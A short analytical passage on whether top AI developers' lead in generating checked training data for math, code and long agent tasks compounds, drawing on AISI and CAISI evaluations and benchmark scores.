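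Developers with the strongest models have an advantage in generating checked solutions to math and programming problems, but it probably won't last long. Much of the value comes from the checker, and a weaker model given more attempts can match a stronger one on problems that the weaker model solves fairly often. The leader gains most on problems that only the newest models can solve. Rivals can soon generate solutions to many of those too, because the best downloadable model is only about three months behind on general ability. Leading developers may extend their head start by hiding their models' reasoning and banning accounts, but the gap so far shows no sign of compounding.

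The case for the feedback loop is strongest for long agent tasks. A stronger model completes far more attempts, and grading the results may also require a strong model. User interactions are especially useful for these tasks and are the hardest kind of data for a rival to copy. GLM-5.2 was seven months behind on AISI's long exercises and four months behind on its short tasks, which is consistent with a larger advantage on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing center for AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

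This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from one model in one field. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of agents that write and run code, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4, according to 佘. The leading developers probably have an advantage in generating data for long tasks, perhaps a few months larger than their advantage for short ones. That advantage would become self-reinforcing only if the gap on long tasks grew with each generation of models, but the gap on AISI's overall cybersecurity measure has been shrinking.
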